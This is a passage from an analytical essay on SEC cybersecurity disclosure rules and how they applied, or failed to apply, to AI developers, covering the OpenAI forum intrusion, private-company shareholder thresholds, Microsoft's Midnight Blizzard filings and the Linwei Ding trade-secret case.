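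If the company does not have some of the required information when it files, it must say so and amend the filing within four business days of getting it. This does not require the company to report every development. Companies may separately have to correct a statement that was wrong when they made it. Courts disagree about whether they must also update a statement that was true when made but has since become misleading.

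The SEC was stricter about accuracy than about lateness. It rejected requests to let companies "furnish" the report, which would have reduced their liability for misleading statements. But missing the deadline is not by itself securities fraud under Rule 10b-5, and it does not end a company's right to use a simplified form for selling new securities.

### The national-security delay

A company can postpone the filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. The delay has up to three stages:

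- The first lasts up to 30 days from the date when the filing was due.
- The second adds up to 30 days if the Attorney General finds that the risk continues.
- The third adds up to 60 days in extraordinary circumstances, and only for national security.

In Halden's case, these stages would end on April 29, May 29 and July 28. After that, only an SEC order could delay disclosure further.

The theft of a leading AI model by a foreign government is a plausible case for such a delay, since investigators might want to watch the thieves without alerting them. But the disclosure itself must create the risk, and a theft can do serious damage to national security without a brief public filing making it worse. An ordinary criminal investigation does not qualify, although many commenters wanted it to. State breach laws often let police delay notices to customers, but the SEC says that such a delay does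 not excuse a company from telling investors. Halden could therefore have to disclose a breach to investors before it notified its own users.

Some commenters also doubted that the process would be quick enough. The law firm Hunton said that, in its experience with state laws, police seldom if ever put such requests in writing. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, pointed out that companies often call CISA first, and that the Defense Department probably has the most interest in when a defense contractor makes an announcement. The SEC replied that any agency could ask the Attorney General to act, and that it needed a single point of contact. Merely asking for a delay does not stop the clock, so a company that has heard nothing by the fourth day has to file. (A separate paragraph allowed telecommunications companies a short delay because of a conflicting rule on customer data.)

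### The yearly description

Item 106 applies to every public company that files an annual report on Form 10-K, whether or not anyone has hacked it. According to eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, a page in the government's online collection of federal regulations, the text in force in June 2026 was still the one adopted in 2023. It requires a company to describe:

- how it finds, judges and handles material cybersecurity risks (the rule's phrase is "processes, if any"), explained well enough for a reasonable investor to follow. Where applicable, it should say whether these processes are part of its general risk management, whether it uses outside consultants or auditors, and whether it checks the risks from its suppliers;
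- whether such risks, including those from past incidents, have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to, and how;
- how the board of directors oversees these risks, which committee is responsible, if any, and how the directors are kept informed;
- management's role, including who is responsible, what expertise they have, how they monitor incidents, and whether they report to the board.

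Item 106 requires a company to describe its processes, "if any", so a company would not break the rule by having none. The SEC said it wanted to inform investors, not to influence how companies protect themselves. Item 106 does not mention AI or model weights. A developer should cover theft of its weights if this is a material risk, but it can do so in general terms and does not have to say whether its defenses could stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

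The final rule requires companies to disclose less than the SEC had proposed. The SEC dropped requirements to describe how a company prevents and detects attacks, its plans for recovery, and any changes it made after earlier incidents. It also dropped a list of risks, including intellectual property theft, that companies would have had to address. The proposal would also have required companies to report when a series of small incidents became material in total. The SEC removed that duty, but broadened the definition of an incident to cover such a series if the events are related.

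The SEC also dropped a plan to make companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. Critics had argued that there weren't enough experts for every board, and that directors oversee many technical subjects without being specialists. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw, who voted for the rule, said in a statement on the SEC's website that the agency should keep considering this disclosure.

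The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wanted companies to include the Item 106 description in registration statements, the documents they file before selling shares to the public, because young companies may face heightened risks. The SEC declined, to reduce the burden on companies. An AI developer that goes public therefore does not have to give this description until its first annual report, although its registration statement must still disclose material cybersecurity risks and incidents under the older rules.

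Foreign companies listed in the United States use different forms. Item 16K of their annual report, Form 20-F, requires the same description. They report incidents on Form 6-K, but only when they have disclosed a material incident abroad, to a stock exchange, or to their shareholders. So a foreign AI developer's duty to tell American investors about a hack depends largely on what its home country requires. Some Canadian companies can follow Canadian disclosure standards instead.

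### The two dissents

Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against the rule. Peirce thought the existing guidance was enough, according to Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog. The majority agreed that disclosure had improved since 2018, but replied that guidance could not make companies report material incidents consistently. The majority has the better argument on this point, because the guidance only encouraged companies to use Form 8-K and set no deadline.

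Peirce also thought the majority was claiming too much power. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements for Public Issuers* quotes her as writing that the majority "rejects financial materiality as the touchstone for its disclosures" and set no meaningful limit in its place. The majority answered that Congress had authorized the SEC to require whatever information was necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors. It pointed to decades of earlier rules on subjects Congress had never listed, such as risk factors and the role of the board.

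Her objection has little force against Item 1.05, which applies only when a company finds an incident material under the usual test. It is stronger against Item 106, which requires every company, even those that face little risk, to describe its board's oversight of cybersecurity. The SEC reasoned that a board's decision to oversee a risk is itself material to investors, but this assumes the point in dispute.

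Peirce argued in her dissent that hackers could use the yearly descriptions to choose targets, and that an extortionist could learn from a Form 8-K how much the victim knew and how badly it was hurt. Uyeda, who also dissented, worried that early disclosure by one company could cause panic about others that used the same supplier. The majority replied that it had removed the details most useful to attackers. It accepted that revealing an incident might still tip off the intruder, but thought investors' need for timely information justified the risk.

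That risk is greater while the intruder is still inside the network and may hurry to take more or destroy the evidence. A thief who has finished copying a model gains little from reading that the owner has noticed. Many companies asked the SEC to let them delay disclosure until they had contained the attack, but it refused.

Uyeda also objected that the rule imposed duties for cybersecurity that exist for no other subject. The majority pointed out that companies already had four business days to report other unexpected events, such as the departure of a director or an auditor. The comparison is fair for the deadline, but an attacker may still be in the company's systems, copying files, while its lawyers write the disclosure.

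## Why private AI labs fell outside, 2012 to 2024

When the SEC adopted its disclosure rule for public companies in July 2023, OpenAI had already had the kind of incident the rule was meant to make public. Early that year an intruder got into its internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI technologies from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April and also informed the board. The public found out in July 2024 from a New York Times story, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

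The newspaper's two anonymous sources said the executives had kept the news private because the intruder took no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI or any other police agency. OpenAI later said in a statement to Jackson (2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*) that it had told its board and employees and fixed the underlying problem.

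The executives may have been right about the intruder. But the FBI investigates who is behind attacks, and a company that doesn't report an attack to the bureau can rely only on its own investigation.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

Some employees worried that if one person could steal OpenAI's secrets, China could too. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on the team trying to keep future AI systems under control. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He showed it to colleagues and a couple of leaders. When a "major security incident" followed a few weeks later, he sent it to about two board members, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

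OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, telling employees that he had leaked information. He said the leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, and that the company had told him it was firing him rather than warning him because of his security memo. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with his account of its security. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the forum intrusion and told the board about it before he joined.

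That last point is hard to reconcile with his account. The newspaper identified the incident he mentioned as the forum intrusion, but he said it happened several weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee. If OpenAI's dates are right, he was probably talking about something else. A note on the interview transcript says that an earlier link pointed to the wrong incident, but it does not identify the right one. So there may have been a second major incident that the public heard of only through a passing remark in a podcast.

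### What the laws required of OpenAI

On the known facts, OpenAI broke no disclosure law. Nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that the messages contained the kinds of personal data that trigger California's breach law, and the GDPR is unlikely to cover American engineers discussing research.

OpenAI told a regulator, its users and the public about the ChatGPT bug of March 2023 within days, but it addressed the theft of design secrets at around the same time in a staff meeting.

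If OpenAI had been a public company and the SEC's Item 1.05 had already been in force, it would have had to decide whether the intrusion was material. Neither of the executives' two reasons for silence would have settled this, because shareholders can lose money over stolen trade secrets even when customer data is safe, and a private individual can sell secrets to a competitor.

OpenAI had treated design details as valuable. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, architecture and training method out of the technical report, citing competition as well as safety. That would have made it awkward to argue a few weeks later that employees' discussions of the latest technology were worth nothing to a rival. But forum posts are fragments, and a rival would still need the code, data and computing power to build anything from them. The newspaper did not report that any competitor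 had obtained the material.

If OpenAI had been a listed company, it could probably have defended not filing over the forum intrusion, as long as it had decided promptly and for reasons to do with investors. It would have had a much harder time calling a theft of GPT-4's weights immaterial. If it had found the intrusion material, it would have had four business days to file. About 15 months actually passed between the staff meeting and the newspaper story. OpenAI would have had difficulty getting the rule's national-security delay, because its executives saw no threat to national security.

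Because no law required the company to disclose incidents, the public depended on people inside it who were willing to talk. The day after Aschenbrenner's interview appeared, a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger whistleblower protections at AI labs and said many of them feared retaliation, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

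### How a very large company stays private

A company has to file public reports with the SEC if it lists its shares on an exchange or sells them in a registered public offering. It can avoid both, but Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act forces it to register its shares, and so to start filing reports, once enough people own them.

Congress added section 12(g) in 1964, when many companies' shares traded outside the exchanges without the disclosure duties that applied to listed companies. This trading had reached nearly 61% of the exchanges' volume, according to *Mythical Unicorns and How to Find Them* (Alon-Beck and Livingstone, 2023). Lawmakers wanted to cover companies whose shares traded actively, but they had no practical way to measure trading activity, so they used the number of shareholders instead.

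Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders. Facebook had 1,070 when it prepared to go public that year, so the old rule would have made it start filing reports even if it had never sold a share to the public. In April 2012 the Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act, or JOBS Act, raised the limit. The SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements*, the 2016 release that put the new thresholds into its rules, explains that a company must now register if, on the last day of its fiscal year, it has more than $10 million in assets and any one class of its shares has either:

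- 2,000 holders of record, or
- 500 holders of record who are not *accredited investors*. (These are mostly institutions and wealthy people. An individual usually qualifies with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting a home.)

The company then has 120 days to register. Any leading AI developer has far more than $10 million in assets, so only the number of holders matters.

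A *holder of record* is whoever the company's records list as the owner, which is often not the person whose money is invested. Under eCFR's *Definition of securities "held of record"*, a corporation, partnership or other organization counts as one holder, however many people have invested through it. Investors often pool their money in a *special purpose vehicle*, a company set up to hold one investment, so 200 people investing through one vehicle add one holder to the count. The JOBS Act also let companies exclude from the count people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan, if the shares were exempt from registration.

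Suppose that Halden, the invented AI developer from the previous section, were still private and had a single class of shares.

| Who has a stake in Halden | People | Holders of record |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with share awards | 6,000 | 0 |
| Investors in three venture capital funds | 1,200 | 3 |
| Investors in 20 special purpose vehicles | 3,000 | 20 |
| Wealthy individuals who own shares directly | 300 | 300 |
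| Total | 10,500 | 323 |

More than ten thousand people would lose money if a thief destroyed Halden's lead, but the company would still be far below the limit. It could add thousands more investors through new investment vehicles. It would need to be more careful about employees selling their shares, because an outsider who buys directly from an employee does count toward the limit. Private companies commonly restrict such sales.

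To prevent evasion, the rule requires a company to count the people behind a form of ownership if it knows, or has reason to know, that shareholders are using that form primarily to get around section 12(g). A venture fund that existed long before it invested in Halden has another purpose. Even a special purpose vehicle has one, since it limits its investors' liability. The word "primarily" therefore gives companies a lot of room to argue that evasion isn't the main purpose.

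Counting the holders of each share class separately also helps companies stay under the limit. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed before the company went public in June 2026, describes two plans that let all its US employees buy shares in a separate class, Class C, while it was private. A company can therefore spread ownership across its whole workforce without necessarily getting closer to the limit.

Alon-Beck and Livingstone collected the number of record holders for companies that went public at valuations above $1 billion between May 2011 and October 2021. They took the numbers from registration statements, using each company's most widely held class of shares. The average more than doubled after the JOBS Act of 2012. Several companies exceeded even the new limit, including Uber with 2,223 holders, Palantir with 2,794 and the software company UiPath with 3,702.

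The study describes these companies as violating section 12(g), but its figures don't establish that, because the totals in a registration statement can include employees whom the rule lets a company leave out. The study is better evidence that large companies used the leeway the law gave them. It also found that many more companies now state in their registration statements that they have more shareholders than their record count suggests. Only 11 did so in the 12 years before the JOBS Act, compared with an average of 49 a year afterwards.

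Platt (2022), in *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown*, thinks the 2,000-holder limit has no real effect, because one holder of record can stand in for thousands of investors. While Congress was debating the JOBS Act, Democrats tried at least four times to give the SEC explicit power to count the real owners instead, and failed each time. SEC officials suggested counting them anyway in 2021 and 2022. Platt doubts that the agency has the authority to do so, though Alon-Beck and Livingstone think it does.

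For AI labs, the exclusion of employees may have mattered more than the higher limit. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023, and equity was a standard part of their pay. Under the old rule, which had a limit of 500 and no general exclusion for employees' shares, OpenAI might well have had to start filing public reports in 2024.

### Raising billions without a prospectus

Staying private is attractive partly because companies can still raise large sums. The SEC's Rule 506 lets them raise unlimited amounts without registering the sale, as long as they sell mainly or only to accredited investors. In 2018 companies raised about $1.5 trillion under the more popular version of the rule, according to SEC figures that Alon-Beck and Livingstone cite.

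The SEC wrote Rule 506 more than 40 years ago for companies so small that disclosure would do the public little good. In a January 2023 speech, Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, argued that this no longer described the companies using it (Axios, *"Unicorn" companies may lose their safe harbor protections*, 2023). According to the speech, as quoted by Cooley PubCo, the number of private startups worth at least $1 billion had grown from 43 in 2013 to about 1,205, with a claimed total value of around $4 trillion. Crenshaw said one of them had given the SEC only a six-page document with no revenue figures (Bloomberg Law, *Private Unicorns Need More Public Reporting, SEC's Crenshaw Says*, 2023).

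Defenders of the exemption usually argue that wealthy and professional investors can look after themselves. This is fairly convincing for a fund that puts $500 million into a lab and can refuse to invest until it gets answers, but less so for someone who has a small share of a special purpose vehicle and may never deal with the lab. The argument also does not cover people who have not invested but could be harmed by a stolen model.

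### What a private lab still had to tell

The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also applies to private companies. It prohibits deceiving someone about a material fact in connection with buying or selling any security, listed or not. In 2018 the SEC used the rule to sue Theranos, a private blood-testing company it accused of raising more than $700 million with false claims about its technology.

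Rule 10b-5 prohibits lies and half-truths, but it does not generally require a company to disclose bad news. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. Suppose Halden, while private, sells new shares after discovering that a thief has copied its main model. Its executives commit fraud if they tell a buyer that nobody has ever breached its systems or that only Halden has the model. If they say nothing about the model's security and the buyer doesn't ask, Halden may not be liable under the rule.

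Large investors normally ask about past breaches. They often have the company state in the purchase contract that it has had no serious breaches except those on an attached list. Halden would have to list the theft or risk a lawsuit, so the investor would learn about it, usually under a promise of confidentiality.

OpenAI was raising money around the time of the forum intrusion. Venture capital firms reportedly put about $300 million into the company in April 2023, the same month executives told staff about the intrusion. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also told those firms.

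Telling the whole staff can also create legal risk for employees who sell their shares. An insider who knows something material about a company must disclose it to the buyer or not sell, and AI labs have let employees sell shares to outside investors. If the stolen secrets were material, an employee who attended the April meeting and later sold to an uninformed buyer took a legal risk. A lab can remove that risk by informing buyers before the sale.

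The information rights that existing investors negotiate vary widely. A large investor typically gets regular financial statements and may get a board seat or the right to send an observer to board meetings. A small one may get very little, and Axios noted that private companies did not have to give investors audited accounts. Employees have some protection under Rule 701, the exemption many private companies use to pay staff in shares. A company that sells more than $10 million of shares under the rule within 12 months must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. A serious theft might belong in that description, though the company can require employees to keep the information secret.

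Contracts with customers usually require a lab to report a breach that exposes the customer's own data. The forum intrusion apparently exposed none, so these clauses would not have required the lab to disclose it. A cloud provider or business partner may have wider rights, such as the right to be told about attacks on shared systems or the theft of technology it has licensed. Such contracts are mostly confidential, and only the parties can enforce them, so a lab that broke one might never face public criticism.

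### Could a listed investor have disclosed it?

Microsoft, a public company, was OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud provider, and had licensed OpenAI's technology for its own products. If a hack at OpenAI had hurt Microsoft badly enough, its shareholders would have had a claim to know about it.

Item 1.05 would not have given them much of one, even if it had been in force. It covers incidents on systems that the public company owns or uses. Microsoft did not control OpenAI, and an internal forum for OpenAI's employees was not a Microsoft system in any ordinary sense. (A public company that owns its AI lab outright, as Google's parent owns Google DeepMind, has to treat the lab's systems as its own.)

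Microsoft's older duties to report material losses and risks applied regardless of whose systems were involved, but the sums were too small to trigger them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and its shares were worth more than $2 trillion in April 2023. Losing the whole investment would have cut Microsoft's value by about 0.65%. Microsoft could have lost more than that, because it was building OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software, and a rival with the same models could have taken customers from both companies. Even so, a few stolen forum posts were very unlikely to be material to Microsoft.

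Microsoft could also disclose only what it knew. It had no seat on OpenAI's board in early 2023 and gained an observer only that November, so telling the board about the incident did not inform Microsoft. The New York Times did not report whether OpenAI told Microsoft separately. Amazon and Google, which invested in Anthropic in 2023, were in much the same position. Their stakes were large for a company of Anthropic's size but small relative to their own businesses.

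If intruders had instead copied OpenAI's weights from Microsoft's servers, Item 1.05 would have applied to Microsoft as the cloud provider, but Microsoft would not necessarily have had to name OpenAI in its filing.

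## The first filings and what they showed about large companies' AI work, 2023 to 2025

Before Item 1.05 took effect, a ransomware group tried to use it against a victim. On November 7, 2023, AlphV, also known as BlackCat, reportedly stole data from MeridianLink, which sells software to the financial industry, and demanded money not to publish it. *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the group then complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had failed to disclose the breach within four business days.

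The SEC complaint over MeridianLink's breach had no legal basis, since the disclosure rule did not apply yet and its four-day deadline starts when a company decides an incident is material, not when the hack occurs. SiliconANGLE's *Ransomware attacks now come with SEC breach complaints* (2023) reports that MeridianLink confirmed the breach and said it had acted immediately to contain it.

The SEC pays rewards to some whistleblowers, but only to individuals who identify themselves, so AlphV was probably not seeking one. Debevoise thought AlphV wanted to make refusing to pay more damaging, since an SEC investigation takes up the victim's time and money and harms its reputation. Commissioner Peirce had warned in her dissent that extortionists would learn from companies' filings, but AlphV tried to exploit the filing deadline instead. A gang with files stolen from OpenAI could not have made the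 same threat, because OpenAI had no duty to file anything.

### How many companies filed

The rule produced fewer filings than its critics feared. By the end of 2024, 26 companies had reported an incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). The SEC had counted 35 Form 8-K reports of material incidents in 2022, before the rule, so the rule did not obviously increase the number of incidents that companies called material.

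Only nine of the 26 companies (35%) reported a material impact, seven in their first filing and two in an amendment. According to JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates*, the last of the 26, a restaurant company whose online ordering had failed, was the first to state at the outset that an incident had materially affected both its operations and its financial condition.

Companies have to file under Item 1.05 only if they have found an incident material, but some filed before determining that, probably to be safe. Reporting early makes it harder to accuse a company of hiding something, and the rule did not forbid voluntary reports. For example, the clothing company V.F. Corporation filed three days before it had to comply, and stated that it did not yet know the full scope of its incident or whether the effects would be material. On January 5, 2024, SEC staff asked it to describe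 the harm to its business, including its reputation and relations with suppliers. V.F. amended the filing but disclosed no further material impacts.

On May 21, 2024, the SEC official Gerding encouraged companies to make voluntary disclosures under other headings, such as Item 8.01, instead of Item 1.05, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents". He reasoned that if every hack appeared under Item 1.05, investors would mistake minor incidents for serious ones and overlook the serious ones.

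Gerding's statement had no legal force, but companies followed it. Debevoise counted 17 companies that used Item 1.05 before the statement and nine that used it in the rest of 2024. The number using Item 8.01 rose from six to 28. Between late May and late July, the staff also sent 14 letters questioning Item 1.05 filings, and these letters probably influenced companies more than the statement did.

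One of those letters went to AT&T, which had reported on July 12, 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records of nearly all its customers. AT&T learned of the theft in April, but the Justice Department twice approved a delay in reporting it, apparently the first known use of the rule's national-security exception. AT&T said in the filing that it had not determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances materially. The staff asked why it had filed under Item 1.05. AT&T answered that an incident could be material without a material impact to report, and the staff disagreed.

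AT&T's argument has some merit. A reasonable investor might well want to know that a telephone company had lost almost every customer's call records, even if nobody could yet show a cost. Gerding had accepted that some incidents are so significant that a company can judge them material before it knows their effects. But he expected the company to give that reason in its filing and to amend the filing later.

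More companies continued to file voluntarily, under Item 8.01, than under Item 1.05. A May 2026 update of Debevoise's count, as reported by the compliance website ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), found that 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, with five using both. Other counts are higher because they count filings rather than companies. *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, from the data vendor edgar.tools, lists 71 filings under Item 1.05, which is plausible if it includes amendments.

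The overlap between the two groups may be small because most of the incidents reported under Item 8.01 really were minor, or because companies used the voluntary item to disclose incidents without ever having to call them material. A company that files under Item 8.01 must still decide about materiality without unreasonable delay, but it does not have to announce a decision that the incident was immaterial. If no Item 1.05 filing follows, readers have to guess what the company concluded. The medical device maker Stryker disclosed an incident under Item 8.01 in March 2026, stating that it had not yet determined the impact, and did not follow up with an Item 1.05 filing, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide by the data vendor sec-api.

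### What the filings contained

Companies that disclosed incidents under Item 1.05 took a median of 4.5 business days from detection to disclosure, by Debevoise's count, and an average of just under eight, compared with an average of 80 days in 2021. The 2021 average covers a different mix of incidents, including many small breaches that companies had little reason to disclose quickly, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

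The first filings gave little detail. Of the 20 companies that reported that someone had accessed or taken data, six described the data in their first filing and nine did so in an amendment. Half of the 26 companies filed an amendment. Six named or described the suspected attacker, and one of these first blamed a foreign state, then corrected this to a criminal group. None disclosed paying a ransom. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) also found that companies filed quickly but gave only minimal detail.

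About two-thirds of the companies reported that an incident had disrupted their operations, and at 14 of them the disruption came at least partly from their own response to the attack. A company knows within hours that it is losing sales when its ordering system is down, but it may need weeks to work out what copied files are worth to someone else. Theft of model weights involves copying files, so the first year's filings show much more about how companies report ransomware than about how they would report a stolen model.

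### Microsoft and Midnight Blizzard

Microsoft's filing of January 19, 2024 comes closest among the early filings to reporting an attack on a leading AI company's secrets. In late November 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and links to the Russian state began trying a few common passwords on many accounts, a method known as password spraying, until it got into an old test account. It used that account's permissions to read the email of some Microsoft employees, including senior leaders and members of the cybersecurity and legal teams. The hackers seem to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

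Microsoft detected the intrusion on Friday, January 12, and removed the hackers from the email accounts on about January 13. It filed its report at 4:39 p.m. the following Friday, after the stock market had closed, according to Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). Monday was a public holiday, so Microsoft filed on the fourth business day after detection. It would have met the deadline even if it had judged the incident material on the day it was detected.

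Microsoft reported its incident under Item 1.05 without clearly judging it material. In its *Form 8-K* (2024), the company stated that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations and that it had not yet determined whether a material effect on its finances was reasonably likely. Four months later, Gerding asked companies to make this kind of filing under Item 8.01 instead.

Microsoft attached a blog post with more detail, in which it said there was no evidence that the hackers had reached source code or AI systems. On March 8 it amended the report in a *Form 8-K/A*, disclosing that the hackers were using what they had found in the emails to get further into its systems.

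| Subject | January 19, 2024 | March 8, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee email | Hackers read and copied some of it | Hackers are using its contents for new attacks |
| Source code | No evidence of access | Access to some repositories |
| AI systems | No evidence of access | Not mentioned |
| Customers | No evidence of access to their environments | No evidence that customer-facing systems hosted by Microsoft were compromised |
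| Effect on operations | Not material | Not material |
| Effect on finances | Not yet determined | Not yet determined |

The AI row matters most here. In January, Microsoft gave investors a direct assurance about its AI systems in a sentence that also covered source code. By March the part about source code was out of date, and Microsoft's amendment did not repeat the rest of the sentence. The omission may mean nothing, since Microsoft also left out other subjects in March and companies normally update only what has changed. But an investor could not tell from the amendment whether the "internal systems" the hackers had reached, or tried to reach, included any that Microsoft used for AI.

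The assurance was also in the blog post, which carries less legal risk than the main text of the report. Microsoft is fully liable for its account of the incident under Item 1.05, but it only "furnished" the blog post, under a different item. Lying there on purpose would still be fraud, but an honest mistake is less risky. In March the two parts differed slightly. Under Item 1.05, Microsoft wrote that the hackers had used the information "to gain, or attempt to gain" access to source code, while in the blog post it wrote that they had succeeded in some cases.

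The amendment also does not state when Microsoft learned about the source code. The post refers only to evidence seen "in recent weeks". Outsiders therefore could not check whether Microsoft had met the four-day deadline for amendments.

The public learned far more about Microsoft's breach than about the intrusion into OpenAI's employee forum the year before. Both companies lost internal messages, and neither concluded that the loss was material. Microsoft disclosed the theft within a week of finding it, while OpenAI kept its breach secret for more than a year. Microsoft might have published something anyway, because it had to notify employees whose email the hackers had read and it sells security products to people who expect such reports. But the rule gave Microsoft a form to use, a deadline, and a reason to file when in doubt.

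### How investors reacted

If hacks at large companies rarely matter to investors, those companies' share prices should barely move after a hack is disclosed. In *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, Block (2025) compared share prices the day before an Item 1.05 filing with prices five trading days after it, for 54 filings by 36 companies up to November 2025. Shares fell by an average of 3.07%. They fell by an average of 7.49% at companies worth less than $2 billion and rose by 0.43% at larger ones. Technology companies did no worse than others.

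The difference between small and large companies is statistically significant, but the study does not subtract the movement of the market as a whole, so a bad week for all shares would look like a reaction to a hack. It also counts every filing as a separate incident, although the three UnitedHealth filings in the sample probably all concern the February 2024 ransomware attack on one of the company's subsidiaries. The finding about size is still believable, because a cleanup that costs $50 million takes a tenth of the value of a $500 million company and a negligible part of Microsoft's.

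Bell's doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), compares Form 8-K with other ways companies disclose breaches. After the rule took effect, companies were more likely to file the form, and so disclosed breaches much sooner after discovery. The first filings became shorter and less specific, but more of them discussed materiality and more had follow-up reports. Share prices reacted more strongly to Form 8-K filings than to other breach disclosures, even after Bell controlled for incident severity. The filings may contain better information or be easier for investors to use, and Bell's results are consistent with either explanation.

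Bell's finding supports the SEC's argument that investors needed their own report, separate from the letters that state breach laws require. It does not show that investors learn everything they would want to know, because both studies cover only incidents that companies chose or felt obliged to disclose. Neither sample would include a theft that a company wrongly judged immaterial.

### The same loss at two companies

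Most large public companies that develop advanced models earn most of their money from other products, so the theft of a model is harder for them to judge than for a developer that sells only models.

Suppose Halden, the invented AI developer from earlier sections, has annual revenue of $2 billion, all from one model. Tolland, an invented technology group, has annual revenue of $100 billion from advertising, office software, cloud computing and an AI division. Thieves copy each company's main model, and each company expects to lose $1 billion of AI sales in the next year as cheap imitations appear.

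Halden loses half its revenue and Tolland loses 1%. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that anything under 5% is probably immaterial. SEC staff warned in 1999 that companies may not rely on such a percentage alone. Still, a lawyer at Tolland who looked only at lost AI sales would be inclined not to file.

Including competitive harm changes the assessment. Suppose Tolland's model also runs its search engine and office software, which bring in $60 billion a year, and there is a 10% chance that a rival will use the copy to take a quarter of those sales.

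| | Tolland | Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected loss of AI sales | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of revenue | 1% | 50% |
| Other sales that depend on the model | $60 billion | None |
| Possible further loss (10% likely) | $15 billion | None |
| Expected total loss | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of revenue | 2.5% | 50% |

Tolland's expected loss is still only 2.5% of revenue, but an investor would probably focus on the one-in-ten chance of losing 15% of sales, which is the kind of risk that leads people to sell shares. Gerding had also told companies to consider harm to their competitiveness as well as their finances, so Tolland should probably file. It could reasonably decide not to if no important product used the stolen model, or if it was about to replace the model with a much better one.

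For Halden, the competitive harm supports the conclusion already drawn from the numbers. The company has no other business, and investors might refuse to fund its next model if they expected it to be stolen too.

The 10% estimate is the weak point because Tolland's own executives have to make it within days, under pressure, and they would prefer a low number. Nobody outside the company would see the estimate unless the SEC or a court asked for it. At a company like Halden, the answer is so clear that a bad estimate hardly matters, but at a very large company the decision may depend entirely on a guess about what a competitor could do with the stolen files.

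### Linwei Ding and Google

In one real case of this kind, Google engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from the company's systems between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Ding, whose arrest prosecutors announced in 2024, had joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that made chips more efficient at training AI models. The material he took concerned the chips and networking hardware in Google's AI data centers, including its own Tensor Processing Units, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). Ding used it to support two startups in China, one of which he had founded.

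A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on January 29, 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The jury took three hours to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The trial lasted 11 days, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding faces up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

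The SEC's definition of an incident covers theft by staff. Most of Ding's copying took place before Item 1.05 applied, but the rule's application depends on when the company discovers and assesses the incident. According to the indictment, Google discovered the main uploads in early January 2024, after Ding had resigned. The rule had been in force for a few weeks by then, so Google's parent, Alphabet, had to consider whether the theft was material.

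Alphabet does not appear to have filed an Item 1.05 report about the theft. The public learned of it in March 2024, when prosecutors announced the charges. After the verdict, a Google vice president said the jury had sent a clear message about the consequences of stealing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

Alphabet had a good case for not filing. Its 2023 revenue was about $307 billion and its shares were worth around $1.7 trillion, so the theft would have had to cost shareholders about $17 billion to reduce the company's value by 1%. The stolen pages described hardware that is very hard to manufacture, and Ding's startup was far from competing with Google. A small chip designer might have lost most of its assets in the same theft.

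The convictions are consistent with this. To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, a jury must find that the information was valuable because it was secret, but need not find that its value was large compared with the victim's other assets. In the same Axios article, a federal prosecutor described such thefts as a risk to national security, which may be true even of secrets that matter little to Alphabet's shareholders.

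Investors in a very large company might care about a much smaller theft if it revealed something about the company's security. Ding copied files for about a year before Google found the main uploads. Whatever the files were worth, that delay was evidence about whether Google could keep its model weights from a determined employee.

### The yearly descriptions

The yearly descriptions that Item 106 requires, which appear in Item 1C of the annual report, should help with that question. In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen analyzed 3,440 of them from 2024, the first year companies had to write one.

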